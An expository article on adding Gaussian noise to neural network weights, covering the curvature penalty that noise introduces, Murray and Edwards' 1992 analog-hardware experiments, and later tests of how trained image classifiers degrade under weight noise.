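# Gaussian noise in neural network weights: noise during training, noise after training, and what the loss of accuracy measures

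## What weight noise is, when it is added and how the damage is scored

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a score for each possible label, through long chains of multiplication and addition. The adjustable numbers in those chains are its weights. A small network has a few hundred weights, and a large language model has hundreds of billions. Training begins with random weights and changes them in many small steps. At each step, the training program computes the loss on a batch of examples. The loss is a number that grows as the outputs move away from the right answers. The program then computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights in the opposite direction. Accuracy is the share of examples on which the right label has the highest score. It is a cruder measure than loss because it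 changes only when a different label gets the highest score, while loss changes smoothly with the weights.

Weight noise means random numbers added to a network's weights, rather than to its inputs or the signals between its layers. Some researchers add it hoping that this helps training find better solutions. Others add it to imitate hardware that stores weights inexactly, or to find out how much disturbance a trained network can tolerate.

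### The size of the noise

Let w be the list of all the network's weights and ε a list of random numbers of the same length. The noisy network has the weights w + ε. Each entry of ε comes from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, written N(0, σ²). About 68% of the entries lie within σ of zero and about 95% within 2σ. One complete list ε is called a noise draw, and a single random seed is enough to reproduce it.

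A value of σ is hard to interpret without knowing how large the weights are. Absolute noise has the same σ for every weight, so σ = 0.01 is 1% of a weight of 1 but 100% of a weight of 0.01. Relative noise sets σ to a fraction of some weight magnitude, and experimenters differ over which magnitude to use. The most fine-grained version makes the noise on each weight proportional to that weight, so a weight of zero receives none. Engineers usually call this version multiplicative noise and call absolute noise additive.

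Coarser versions use one magnitude for a whole group of weights. *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology* (Sulyok, Palla and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean weight magnitude of each layer. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest weight in each filter, which is the group of weights that produces one output channel of a layer. It does this because analog chips map the weights onto a limited range of electrical conductance, so the error is a fraction of that range. *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2024) uses the length of the whole filter, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

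Because of these choices, two papers can report the same σ for very different amounts of noise. For example, a filter with 576 weights has a length 24 times its root-mean-square weight. If σ = 0.01 is relative to the filter's length, the noise on each weight is about 24% of a typical weight, compared with about 1% if σ is relative to the mean magnitude. Absolute noise has a different problem, which is that rescaling the weights can change the test result even when every output stays the same.

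### Three moments at which to add it

Training noise enters at every step of training. The program draws a fresh ε, computes the gradient at w + ε, applies the update to the clean weights w, and throws ε away. Li and colleagues write the rule in one line:

w_next = w − γ · ∇L(w + ε)

Here γ is the step size and ∇L(w + ε) is the gradient of the loss at the noisy point. This kind of training is now called random weight perturbation (RWP). It needs one gradient per step, like ordinary training, so it adds almost no computation.

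Because the update goes to w, the noise does not build up from step to step. An older family of methods adds noise after the gradient step and leaves it there, which helps training escape saddle points, where the loss is flat but not at a minimum. Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022) distinguish the two families in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*. They point out that noise used only for the gradient can also be seen as noise that stays in the weights for one step before the program subtracts it and adds a new draw.

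In a one-time disturbance, the experimenter copies the weights at a chosen training step, adds a single noise draw to the copy, and continues training both versions without adding more noise. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) uses this design with several kinds and sizes of disturbance. At the end of training, it compares the two networks by their loss barrier, which is the rise in loss along the straight line between their weights. Because many ordinary updates follow the disturbance, the comparison measures its effect on where training ends up, rather than how well a network works while its weights are noisy.

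Test noise is added after training. The experimenter measures the clean accuracy, adds a random draw of noise to the trained weights, and evaluates the network again without retraining. The experimenter then restores the original weights and repeats the procedure with other draws and other values of σ. The degradation curve plots average accuracy or loss against σ. Sulyok and colleagues ran a simple test of this kind on small image classifiers that lacked 99% of the possible connections in their first three layers, and accuracy fell quickly on all four datasets.

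### What noise adds to the average loss

For small noise, one short calculation covers both training noise and test noise. Near w, the loss is approximately a level plus a slope plus a curvature:

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + Σ g_i ε_i + ½ Σ H_ij ε_i ε_j

g_i is the slope of the loss along weight i. The Hessian, H, is the table of the loss's second derivatives. Its entry H_ij is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes. The diagonal entry H_ii is the curvature along weight i alone. When H_ii is large, the loss rises steeply on both sides of a narrow valley.

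Now average over many noise draws. Each ε_i is positive as often as it is negative, so the slope term averages to zero. The noise on one weight is independent of the noise on another, so the products ε_i ε_j with i different from j average to zero as well. Only the squares are left, and each ε_i² averages σ². For absolute noise this gives

E[L(w + ε)] ≈ L(w) + (σ²/2) · tr H

where E stands for the average over draws and tr H, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of H. For noise proportional to each weight, ε_i² averages σ²w_i², and the result is

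E[L(w + ε)] ≈ L(w) + (σ²/2) · Σ w_i² H_ii

After training, w is fixed, and the extra term can be measured by subtracting the clean loss from the average noisy loss. The difference reflects the curvature of the loss around the trained network. During training, w can change, so the optimiser (the program that updates the weights) can lower the sum of the two terms by moving to a flatter region as well as by fitting the data better. The extra term then acts as a penalty and the noise as a regulariser, which is something added to training that steers it towards some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Alan Murray and Peter Edwards had derived a penalty of this kind for small networks by 1992. An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, described the effect as pressure towards an output that varies smoothly with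 the weights.

The optimiser never computes the average loss over noise draws. Orvieto and colleagues note that the gradient at a single draw is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average loss, so fresh draws over many steps do the averaging. Using single draws makes the training path rougher. The slope term averages to zero, but Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, warn that it can still have large effects on training. Orvieto and colleagues found that the variance explodes in very wide networks as the number of disturbed neurons grows, and they avoid this by adding noise to one layer at a time. Li and colleagues prove a bound on how far training with noise can settle. The bound includes a term proportional to σ² times the number of weights, which does not shrink however long training continues.

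Whether a lower tr H makes a network better is a separate question. Dauphin and colleagues, who print the expansion without the factor ½, split H into two parts. The Gauss–Newton part reflects how strongly the outputs respond to the weights, and for the usual losses it never contributes negative curvature. The remainder reflects the curvature of the outputs as functions of the weights, and it can have either sign. Theorists have often left it out because it disappears once the network fits its training data perfectly. A proof by Orvieto and colleagues supports leaving it out when the model can fit the data exactly and σ goes to zero.

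Dauphin and colleagues tested the omission on two standard image classifiers trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Penalising the Gauss–Newton part alone improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.6%. Weight noise, which penalises both parts, brought little improvement on either dataset. These results are compatible with the proof, which concerns the best possible solution under vanishing noise, while the experiments concern real training runs with noise of a finite size. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof on whether training noise helps by lowering curvature.

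### One neuron, worked by hand

A single linear neuron with two weights has output w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and loss ½(w·x − y)², where y is the target. The second derivatives of this loss with respect to the weights are H_ij = x_i x_j, so tr H = x₁² + x₂². For x = (3, 4), the trace is 25. Absolute noise with σ = 0.1 then adds ½σ² tr H = 0.005 × 25 = 0.125 to the average loss. This figure is exact because the loss is quadratic in the weights.

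The extra loss term does not depend on the weights w, so adding noise to the finished neuron raises the loss by 0.125 whatever the neuron has learned. Training with the same noise cannot reduce this increase.

With relative noise, which is proportional to each weight, the extra term is instead 0.005 × (9w₁² + 16w₂²), or 0.18 for w = (2, 0). Doubling the weights would quadruple it, so it acts as a penalty on large weights. If the target is y = 6, the weights (2, 0) and (1, 0.75) both fit it exactly, but the noise adds only 0.09 for the second pair. Training on the average noisy loss therefore favours the smaller weights, whereas clean training favours neither solution. Sum, Leung and Ho (2009), in *On Objective Function, Regularizer, and Prediction Error of a Learning Algorithm*, found much the same for functional-link networks, which apply adjustable weights to fixed transformations of the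 input. Under mild conditions, the penalty suited to multiplicative noise is essentially weight decay, the ordinary penalty on the sum of squared weights.

The one-line rule for training noise leaves out the gradient of this penalty, and some papers got this wrong for years. The rule holds ε constant while computing the gradient, although relative noise grows with w. For the single neuron, the gradient at the noisy point is ((w + ε)·x − y)·x. Its average over draws is (w·x − y)·x, which is the gradient of the clean loss without the penalty. To include the penalty, the program has to write each noisy weight as w_i(1 + σz_i), with z_i drawn from N(0, 1), and differentiate through the whole expression. The average gradient then gains the missing term, σ²w_i x_i².

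Ho, Leung and Sum (2010), in *Convergence and Objective Functions of Some Fault/Noise-Injection-Based Online Learning Algorithms*, studied radial basis function networks, whose output is a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions. They proved that injecting additive or multiplicative weight noise while training these networks minimises only the ordinary squared error, so it cannot make them more tolerant of faults. Han, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *Online training and its convergence for faulty networks with multiplicative weight noise*, later gave a training rule that does improve fault tolerance in such networks. *Objective functions of online weight noise injection training algorithms for MLPs* (2011) shows that, for networks with several layers of adjustable weights, training with additive noise minimises the average error of the noisy network, but training with multiplicative noise minimises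 a different quantity.

Absolute noise has an effect in layered networks because the weights there multiply one another. Two one-weight neurons in a row give the output w₂w₁x. When x = 1, the trace of H is w₁² + w₂². The weights (4, 1) and (2, 2) both multiply the input by 4, but to second order, noise with σ = 0.1 adds 0.085 to the loss of the first pair and 0.04 to that of the second. Training with noise will therefore favour the balanced pair. Orvieto and colleagues extend this analysis to two layers of any size without nonlinearities, and derive a penalty that favours low-rank solutions, in which the network responds to only a few independent combinations of its inputs.

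### Why accuracy can hold and then fall

The average loss grows in proportion to σ² while the noise is small. Accuracy follows another law. Let the neuron answer "yes" when w·x is above zero, and suppose that "yes" is correct and that w·x equals m. This m is the margin, the distance between the score and the point at which the answer changes. Noise shifts the score by ε·x, which is again a Gaussian number, with standard deviation σ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector. The answer flips when the shift is below −m, and the probability of that is

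Φ(−m / (σ‖x‖))

where Φ(t) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below t. The input x = (3, 4) has length 5. With a margin of 1 the figures are as follows, next to the extra squared loss that absolute noise causes at the same input.

| σ | Probability that the answer flips | Extra squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003% | 0.031 |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 15.9% | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 30.9% | 2.0 |

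Each doubling of σ multiplies the extra loss by four. The chance of a wrong answer rises about 700-fold at the first doubling and sevenfold at the next, then levels off towards 50%. A test set contains many examples with different margins, and its accuracy stays steady as long as the shifts are small compared with most of those margins. Accuracy can therefore stay the same despite considerable damage, because the margins can shrink on every example without changing any answer.

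The formula is exact only for one layer, because noise in the early layers of a deep network passes through all the later ones, but the same shape appears in deep networks too. Jacobson and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 without noise, then tested it with noise scaled to each filter's largest weight. Accuracy was 79.3% with no noise, 77.2% at σ = 0.02, 72.0% at 0.03, 56.2% at 0.05 and 47.1% at 0.07. Raising σ from 0 to 0.02 lowered accuracy by about 2 points, while raising it from 0.03 to 0.05 lowered it by nearly 16, so testing only up to 0.02 would have made the network look tolerant of noise.

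### Scoring the damage

The simplest score is the accuracy lost at a fixed σ. For this ResNet-18 it is 7.4 points at σ = 0.03 and 23.1 points at σ = 0.05. The score is easy to understand, but it depends entirely on the σ chosen. When two degradation curves cross, the choice of σ determines which scores worse. For example, Sulyok and colleagues found that shuffling the weights did slightly more harm than Gaussian noise at low strengths but less at high ones.

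Another way to score the damage is to choose a loss of accuracy and report the smallest σ that causes it. In the ResNet-18 figures, accuracy falls by five points at a σ of about 0.026, estimated by straight-line interpolation between the measured values. This measure suits an engineer who must choose a component that keeps the loss within a set limit. It doesn't show how accuracy changes beyond that threshold, where it may fall slowly in one network and sharply in another.

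Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022), in *Walking Noise*, use a score that draws on the whole curve, the midpoint noise level μ. It is the σ at which half the accuracy range has gone, the range running from the best accuracy a_max down to the accuracy of guessing, a_min. They fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the measured accuracies:

F(σ) = a_min + (a_max − a_min) / (1 + e^((σ − μ)/s))

The number s sets how gradual the fall is. At σ = μ the fraction is one half, so accuracy is midway between a_max and a_min. For a ten-class task with a best accuracy of 70%, that is 40%, not 35%, because guessing gives 10%. The fit counts points with less uncertainty more heavily and returns μ with an error estimate.

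Borras and colleagues add noise to the outputs of layers, not to the weights, and they train a separate network at each noise level. Their μ therefore measures how much noise a design can learn to tolerate, which is more than a network trained without noise can tolerate. The same definition works for noise added to weights at test time, provided the measurements continue until accuracy has fallen halfway to the level of guessing. The ResNet-18 measurements stop too early, because the midpoint between 79.3% and the 1% expected from guessing is about 40%, and accuracy is still 47.1% at the largest σ tried.

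Sometimes there is no midpoint. When Borras and colleagues trained networks with multiplicative noise on a single layer, noise with a σ of up to 10¹⁰ in some layers reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by no more than 10 points. The noisy layer's outputs had separated into two clusters, one near zero and one very large, so multiplying them by noise left the clusters distinct. The researchers had to score those layers by the accuracy that remained.

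Each score depends on the noise draws used to compute it. The 72.0% at σ = 0.03 is an average over ten draws and three separately trained copies of the network. Jacobson and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.05 points between noise draws and 1.06 points between trained copies. A single draw could easily have given 69% or 75%, which is enough to reverse a comparison between two networks that differ by a few points. Averaging ten independent draws cuts the uncertainty from noise draws to about one point. More draws do not reduce the spread between trained copies, which is the larger of the two at σ = 0.07 (3.64 points against 2.54). Both spreads are small at σ = 0.02, so a few draws may be enough there, where the curve is flat, but too few where accuracy falls steeply.

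Small differences deserve suspicion even when a paper reports them confidently. Sulyok and colleagues compared two ways of regrowing connections during training, one random and one guided by a prediction of which connections were missing. They write in their results section that the guided networks tolerated weight noise slightly better, but in their discussion they write that the random ones did.

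The mean over draws also doesn't show how bad the worst cases are. If each manufactured chip has its own fixed errors, the mean describes the production run, but the worst draw is more useful to the buyer of one bad chip. The worst result tends to get worse with more draws, so it is useful only when reported with the number of draws. Even the worst random draw is not the worst possible disturbance. Li and colleagues compared random noise in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a disturbance along the gradient, the kind used in sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains on the loss at a nearby point chosen to make that loss high. The random noise had to move the weights roughly a hundred times as far to raise the training loss by the same amount.

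## Murray and Edwards, 1992: noise in training, damage afterwards

Around 1990, engineers were building chips that ran neural networks on analog circuits. These circuits represent numbers as physical quantities, such as voltages or pulse lengths, and need only a few transistors to multiply them. This saves space and power, but multiplying the same two numbers gives a slightly different result each time, whereas a digital chip, which stores numbers as bits, always gives the same result. A University of Edinburgh team that included Churcher, Baxter and Alan Murray built an analog chip that could process about 360 million connections per second.

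Many engineers believed that any inaccuracy during training would harm learning, which would have made analog chips poorly suited to training networks. Edwards (1994), in *Analogue imprecision in MLPs implications and learning improvements*, separated accuracy from precision. A circuit is accurate if its results are right on average, and precise if they vary little. Good design can make an analog circuit very accurate, but its precision remains limited. Edwards found that, for a variety of problems, precision mattered much less than accuracy, and imprecision could even help learning.

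Murray and Edwards published the first results of this work in 1992, in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*. They imitated the imprecision in software by adding noise to the weights during training, then removed weights from the trained networks to test how well the networks tolerated damage. The networks were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), whose units form successive layers. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that gives a number between 0 and 1. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units.

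### The two terms that noise adds

Murray and Edwards started from the squared error. For one training example, let o_k be the k-th output of the network and e_k the difference between that output and its target. The loss is ½ Σ e_k². Noise changes each weight w_i to w_i(1 + Δ_i), where the Δ_i are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ. This shifts each output by some amount d_k, and the loss becomes

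½ Σ (e_k + d_k)² = ½ Σ e_k² + Σ e_k d_k + ½ Σ d_k²

They then expanded d_k to second order in the noise and averaged over time, which removes the linear terms. The product e_k d_k leaves a term with the second derivative of the output, and d_k² leaves the square of its first derivative. Together they add

(σ²/2) · Σ_k Σ_i w_i² [ (∂o_k/∂w_i)² + e_k · ∂²o_k/∂w_i² ]

This is the general expansion's penalty for noise proportional to each weight, with the curvature H_ii written out for a squared error. Dauphin and colleagues later split the Hessian into two parts, whose diagonal entries are the two terms in the brackets. Murray and Edwards used the second term to explain why training might become faster.

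The first term is never negative. It grows when the output depends strongly on individual weights, and because it sums squares, it is smaller when the same total dependence is spread over many weights. Suppose the products w_i · ∂o/∂w_i add up to 1. If one weight supplies all of it, the sum of squares is 1. If ten weights supply a tenth each, it is 0.1. Murray and Edwards therefore predicted that networks trained with noise would rely a little on many weights, and so would be damaged less when some of the weights failed.

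They used the same term to predict better performance on new data. For a weight that leads into a hidden unit, the derivative of the output contains the slope of that unit's sigmoid. This slope is greatest when the unit's value is ½ and almost zero when the value is close to 0 or 1. The penalty therefore pushes hidden units towards 0 or 1, where small changes in the input are less likely to switch them on or off.

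The second term can have either sign because it contains the error. A sigmoid unit with one weight, an input of 1 and a target of 1 shows this. The table gives both terms, including the factor w², at three stages of learning.

| Output | First-derivative term | Error times second derivative | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.049 | −0.148 | −0.098 |
| 0.9 | 0.039 | 0.035 | 0.074 |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

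At an output of 0.2, far from the target, the sigmoid curves upwards, so noise raises the output on average and lowers the average loss. At 0.9 both terms are positive, and at 0.99 both are almost zero. Murray and Edwards described the negative values as a kind of look-ahead, in which noise early in training can favour weights with a higher clean loss if they lie in a more promising region. They also derived an average update for the weights that lead into the output units. Its extra term contains the second derivatives for all the weights in the network, so each weight's update depends on how the output would respond to changes in the others.

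There is a gap between this expansion and what training does. The expansion describes the average loss of the noisy network, which training with multiplicative noise does not minimise, as *Objective functions of online weight noise injection training algorithms for MLPs* showed. The full gradient of the penalty along weight i has two parts:

σ² w_i H_ii + (σ²/2) Σ_j w_j² · ∂H_jj/∂w_i

On average, the usual training rule supplies only the second part, which moves the weights towards lower curvature. It lacks the part that comes from the noise growing with the weight. The expansion is therefore a reasonable guide to what might happen, but the predictions need support from the experiments.

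### How the networks were trained

Murray and Edwards used two classification tasks. In the first, the network received a greyscale patch of 16 × 16 pixels from a picture of a face and had to decide whether it showed an eye. The patches without eyes came from random places elsewhere in the faces. In the second, the character encoder, the network received one of the 26 letters as a grid of 5 × 5 black or white pixels and had to switch on the output unit for that letter, with one unit per letter.

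Murray and Edwards trained their networks with "virtual targets", a faster-converging variant of backpropagation (the standard way of computing the gradient) that Murray had developed. The noise was uniform instead of Gaussian, so every value of Δ between −Δ_max and Δ_max was equally likely. At a level of 40%, a weight of 2 could take any value from 1.2 to 2.8. The standard deviation of this noise is about 23% of the weight, which is the figure to compare with a Gaussian σ. They applied noise in the same way to the units' thresholds, which set how much input a unit needs to switch on.

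The program reduced the noise smoothly to a minimum of 1% as the largest error on any output shrank. The noise was therefore strongest early in training, when the errors are large and the second-derivative term has most influence. The last adjustments take place with almost no noise, so any tolerance in the finished network has to come from the solution that training has reached. Murray and Edwards did not compare this schedule with constant noise, so its own contribution is unknown. In 2026, Jacobson and colleagues instead raised the noise during training.

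To average out the effect of the random starting weights, Murray and Edwards trained 35 networks for each task at each of five noise levels: 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. They found further improvements above 40%, but training became chaotic there.

### Removing weights

To test fault tolerance, Murray and Edwards randomly removed up to about a quarter of the weights and measured accuracy on the training data. This measures how much of what a network has learned survives damage, but not how well it handles new examples. On both tasks, accuracy fell gradually, and more slowly in the networks trained with noise.

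Removing a weight means setting Δ_i = −1, a change of 100%, whereas the noise during training never changed a weight by more than 40%. Removal also leaves the other weights untouched, while noise changes every weight slightly. If each weight is removed with probability q, the variance of the resulting shift in an output is, to first order, q(1 − q) Σ (w_i · ∂o/∂w_i)². The first penalty term contains the same sum, so the derivation gives reason to expect the slower decline. But removal also shifts the average output, which the penalty does not directly limit, and a first-order formula is crude for such large changes. Murray and Edwards did not test the finished networks with weight noise, so the experiment shows that training with noise helped against weight removal, but not how much it helped against noise.

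Murray and Edwards also deliberately limited the size of the networks, so that there were fewer spare connections to absorb the damage. This makes the effect of training noise easier to see. A large network with many spare connections may already tolerate the loss of some weights, so it might gain less from noise in training.

### Unseen faces and shorter training

For the eye task, Murray and Edwards tested the networks on faces that had played no part in training:

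| Noise level in training | Unseen patches classified correctly |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.9% |
| 10% | 70.4% |
| 20% | 70.4% |
| 30% | 72.5% |
| 40% | 75.4% |

Accuracy rose by 7.6 points from no noise to 40% noise, which removed nearly a quarter of the errors, but going from 10% to 20% changed almost nothing. The published figures do not include the spread among the 35 networks, so it is hard to say how reliable the smaller steps are, though the overall rise is large. There was also no comparison with weight decay or any other regulariser. A network that misclassifies a third of new patches has plenty of room for improvement, and another method might have done as well.

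The encoder had only 26 possible inputs, so there were no new letters to test. Murray and Edwards added Gaussian noise to the pixels instead, and the networks trained with more weight noise recognised more of the distorted letters. This fits the prediction about hidden units that are firmly on or off.

Murray and Edwards measured training time on the encoder from 1,000 random starting points at each noise level. The average time fell at levels up to about 30% and became erratic above that. They also tracked the error multiplied by the second derivative, which shrank faster with 7% noise than without noise. This agrees with their account of the second term but does not prove that the term caused the faster training.

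The largest gain in accuracy came at 40%, where Murray and Edwards say that the expansion is not quantitatively valid. For the sigmoid unit in the earlier table, at an output of 0.99, uniform noise of 40% adds about 0.00020 to the average loss, while the second-order formula gives 0.00011. The formula has the right sign but only about half the right size. Their conclusion that the mathematical predictions are "perfectly general" therefore goes further than the evidence. Results on two small tasks do show that imprecision during training need not be harmful.

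### Recurrent networks and other kinds of noise

Jim, Horne and Giles, in *Effects of Noise on Convergence and Generalization in Recurrent Networks*, extended the method to networks that read a string one symbol at a time and use the same weights at each step. They tested all eight combinations of three choices: whether the noise was additive or multiplicative, whether it changed at every symbol or once per string, and whether each new draw replaced the previous one or was added to it.

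The task was to recognise strings of zeros and ones in which both digits occur an even number of times. The networks had three or four recurrent units. They learned from the 1,023 strings of up to nine digits, starting with the shortest 31 and adding more as training went on. The full data set contained 8,191 strings of up to twelve digits. Each data point came from 500 simulations. The networks ran without noise during testing.

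Jim and colleagues expected additive noise at every symbol to work best. Multiplicative noise acts partly as weight decay, and they argued that small weights are a disadvantage here because a recurrent network needs large ones to keep its units firmly on or off. Otherwise, its internal state drifts as the string gets longer. In the simulations, additive noise at every symbol did give the best overall results, whether or not it accumulated. Accumulating noise reached its best results at lower amplitudes and had a narrower useful range. When noise accumulated from string to string, training failed in every run. Contrary to one prediction, the multiplicative versions that converged all performed about equally well.

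With low-amplitude noise, some networks learned faster and generalised better. In *An analysis of noise in recurrent neural networks*, Jim, Giles and Horne (1996) also tested the best kind of noise on a randomly generated grammar with six states. Units that are firmly on or off suit a task with binary inputs and answers, but the researchers were unsure how pressure towards such units would affect other tasks.

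An's simulations gave a reason for this caution. *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* compared noise in the inputs, outputs, weights and weight changes of feedforward networks on one regression problem and one classification problem. Input noise improved generalisation on both problems, and weight noise improved it only on the classification problem. Noise in the outputs or weight changes had practically no effect. Weak output noise only adds a constant to the average loss, so it doesn't favour any set of weights over another.

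Input noise favours a network whose output changes little when the input changes, which directly helps with new examples that resemble old ones. Weight noise favours a network whose output changes little when the weights change, which helps with new examples only if the output also changes little when the input changes. The two properties may have gone together in the eye task, but that was a classification problem, as was every other task that Murray and Edwards or Jim and colleagues used.

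Edwards and Murray (1997), in *Penalty terms for fault tolerance*, added two penalties for roughness to the loss and compared them with their earlier method of training with weight noise. On one artificial and one real task, the penalties could also make networks tolerant of a realistic model of hardware errors. This supports the idea that smoothness was responsible for the tolerance, since the penalties produced tolerance without random noise.

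A year later, Edwards and Murray (1998), in *Fault-Tolerance via Weight Noise in Analog VLSI Implementations of MLP*, trained networks with noise in software and ran them on EPSILON, an analog processor card developed at Edinburgh. The networks tolerated the card's errors, but they needed a larger dynamic range (the span between the smallest and largest values a circuit can represent), and the card's range was limited. Large weights that keep units firmly on or off may partly explain this need. The method is still used for analog hardware, where *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes training with noise as a fundamental tool.

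## Trained image classifiers tested with noise they never saw

Murray and Edwards left open how well a trained network works with noisy weights. Engineers returned to the question in the mid-2010s, after finding that image classifiers could work with only two values per weight, which saves memory and suits low-precision chips. Merolla, Appuswamy and colleagues at IBM's Almaden laboratory tested whether networks trained for such coarse weights would also withstand other changes, including Gaussian noise, in *Deep neural networks are robust to weight binarization and other non-linear distortions* (2016).

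### Noise nearly as large as the weights

Merolla and colleagues trained six networks of the same eight-layer design on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Four followed the rule for training noise, except that the program computed each gradient at a copy of the weights altered in some other way. In one version, the copy kept only the sign of each weight. In another, each weight became +α or −α at random, where α is the largest weight magnitude in the layer, with the odds set so that the average equalled the original weight. The other two networks trained without altered copies. The program also clipped the weights in five of the six networks, cutting back any that an update had pushed beyond a fixed limit.

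After training, the researchers added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σα to every weight. Without this noise, the network trained with random signs misclassified 8.1% of the test images, and at σ = 0.55 it misclassified 11%. A pretrained network they had downloaded for comparison misclassified 10.4% without noise, and its error rose at much smaller values of σ.

Merolla and colleagues expressed the result as 0.68 effective bits per weight. They used a formula from information theory for the amount of information that a number can carry through Gaussian noise:

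½ log₂(1 + Q_w / Q_n)

Q_w is the mean squared weight and Q_n is the mean squared noise. At σ = 0.55, Q_n is 0.30α². The formula gives 0.68 bits when Q_w is about 1.57 times Q_n, so the root-mean-square weight must have been about 0.69α, and the noise about 80% of a typical weight. Each noisy weight therefore carried less information than a plus or minus sign, which takes one bit. The 0.68 bits is an upper limit on the information that survives the noise, and does not mean that the network can be stored in 0.68 bits per weight.

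A typical weight of 0.69α is unusually close to the maximum, α. If 100,000 weights followed a bell curve, the largest would be more than four times the root-mean-square weight, so noise of 0.55α would be more than twice a typical weight. Clipping leaves many weights near the limit, which lowers α and therefore the noise. Some of the clipped networks' tolerance comes from setting the noise in proportion to α.

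The random signs also disturbed the weights more during training than the Gaussian noise did in the test, although the network had never trained with Gaussian noise. When a weight w becomes +α or −α with average w, the variance of the change is α² − w². For the typical weight implied by the 0.68 bits, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.73α at every training step, compared with 0.55α in the test.

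The two networks without altered copies are closer to a test of ordinary training. Both tolerated some Gaussian noise, and the clipped one tolerated more. When Merolla and colleagues kept only the signs of the weights, error rose from 10.0% to 11.3% in the clipped network and from 11.4% to 14.9% in the unclipped one. When they rounded each weight to −α, 0 or +α, error was 11.2% in the clipped network but 90% in the unclipped one, the same as random guessing. This rounding sets every weight below half the maximum in magnitude to zero, which probably included nearly all the weights in the unclipped network.

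This tolerance of coarse weights depended on the task. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, rounding the weights or keeping only their signs made an unclipped network far less accurate. A clipped network kept most of its accuracy, but its error with unaltered weights was about 7 percentage points higher than the unclipped network's at the same stage of training. Merolla and colleagues reported no Gaussian-noise test on ImageNet.

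### Repairing the network before measuring it

The IBM networks used batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean of each unit's summed input over a batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. A finished network normally uses means and standard deviations stored during training, but these no longer match the summed inputs once noise has changed the weights. Merolla and colleagues recomputed them on the training data after every change to the weights.

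Suppose a unit has 100 inputs, each varying independently between examples with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Weight noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 shifts the summed input by a constant, typically of size 1, and adds an error of typical size 0.5 that differs from example to example. Recomputing the mean removes the constant shift, which makes up 80% of the mean squared error. Recomputing the standard deviation brings the scale back to normal, but the varying error remains and can still affect the later layers.

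*Robust Processing-In-Memory Neural Networks via Noise-Aware Normalization*, a 2020 paper on analog chips, uses the same recalculation to adapt a trained network to noise, recomputing the statistics with the noise already in the weights. The 11% error is therefore the error after both the noise and this correction, and Merolla and colleagues did not measure how much the correction lowered it.

It also complicates the comparison with the downloaded network. That network's design dates from 2013, two years before batch normalisation, so it probably had no statistics to recompute. It also differed from the other six in architecture and software. Merolla and colleagues were puzzled that it failed so early when their own unclipped network did not. They suspected that tuning a network for the best score tends to make it fragile, but their experiment cannot separate that explanation from the others.

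### Five ImageNet models in 2026

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) tested larger networks and did not repair them after adding noise. Their paper, *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, is about removing the influence of particular training data from a model. They wanted to show that two models with nearly the same weights can behave very differently. They added absolute Gaussian noise to all the weights of five pretrained ImageNet classifiers and measured accuracy on 5,000 images. For each model, they tried eight values of σ between 0.0005 and 0.1 and reported the smallest that lowered accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

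| Model | Largest σ tried below the threshold | Threshold σ | Accuracy before | Accuracy at threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 81.2% | 31.7% |
| RepVGG-A2 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 77.0% | 0.08% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 81.5% | 41.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.005 | 0.01 | 82.7% | 40.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 77.8% | 19.7% |

The thresholds differ by a factor of 20, but the tested values of σ are widely spaced. Each model lost less than ten points at one value and at least 40 at the next, so the σ at which it would lose exactly ten points lies somewhere in between. That σ could differ about twofold between ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, even though they have the same threshold. RepVGG-A2 lost fewer than ten points at 0.001 but classified only 4 of the 5,000 images correctly at 0.002, about as many as guessing would. ResNet-50's threshold is half that of RepVGG-A2,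 but at that threshold it still classified nearly a third of the images correctly.

All these figures come from one random seed. Another seed would be unlikely to undo a fall of 40 points, but it could lower a threshold by one step if the loss at the next lower σ was already close to ten points.

Normalisation may also have affected the ranking. ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T use layer normalisation, which adjusts to the noise because it computes a new mean and standard deviation for every input. ResNet-50, RepVGG-A2 and EfficientNet-B0 use batch normalisation with stored statistics, and Alkhatib and colleagues do not mention recalculating them after adding the noise. This might have put ResNet-50 and RepVGG-A2 at a disadvantage, although EfficientNet-B0 tolerated the most noise.

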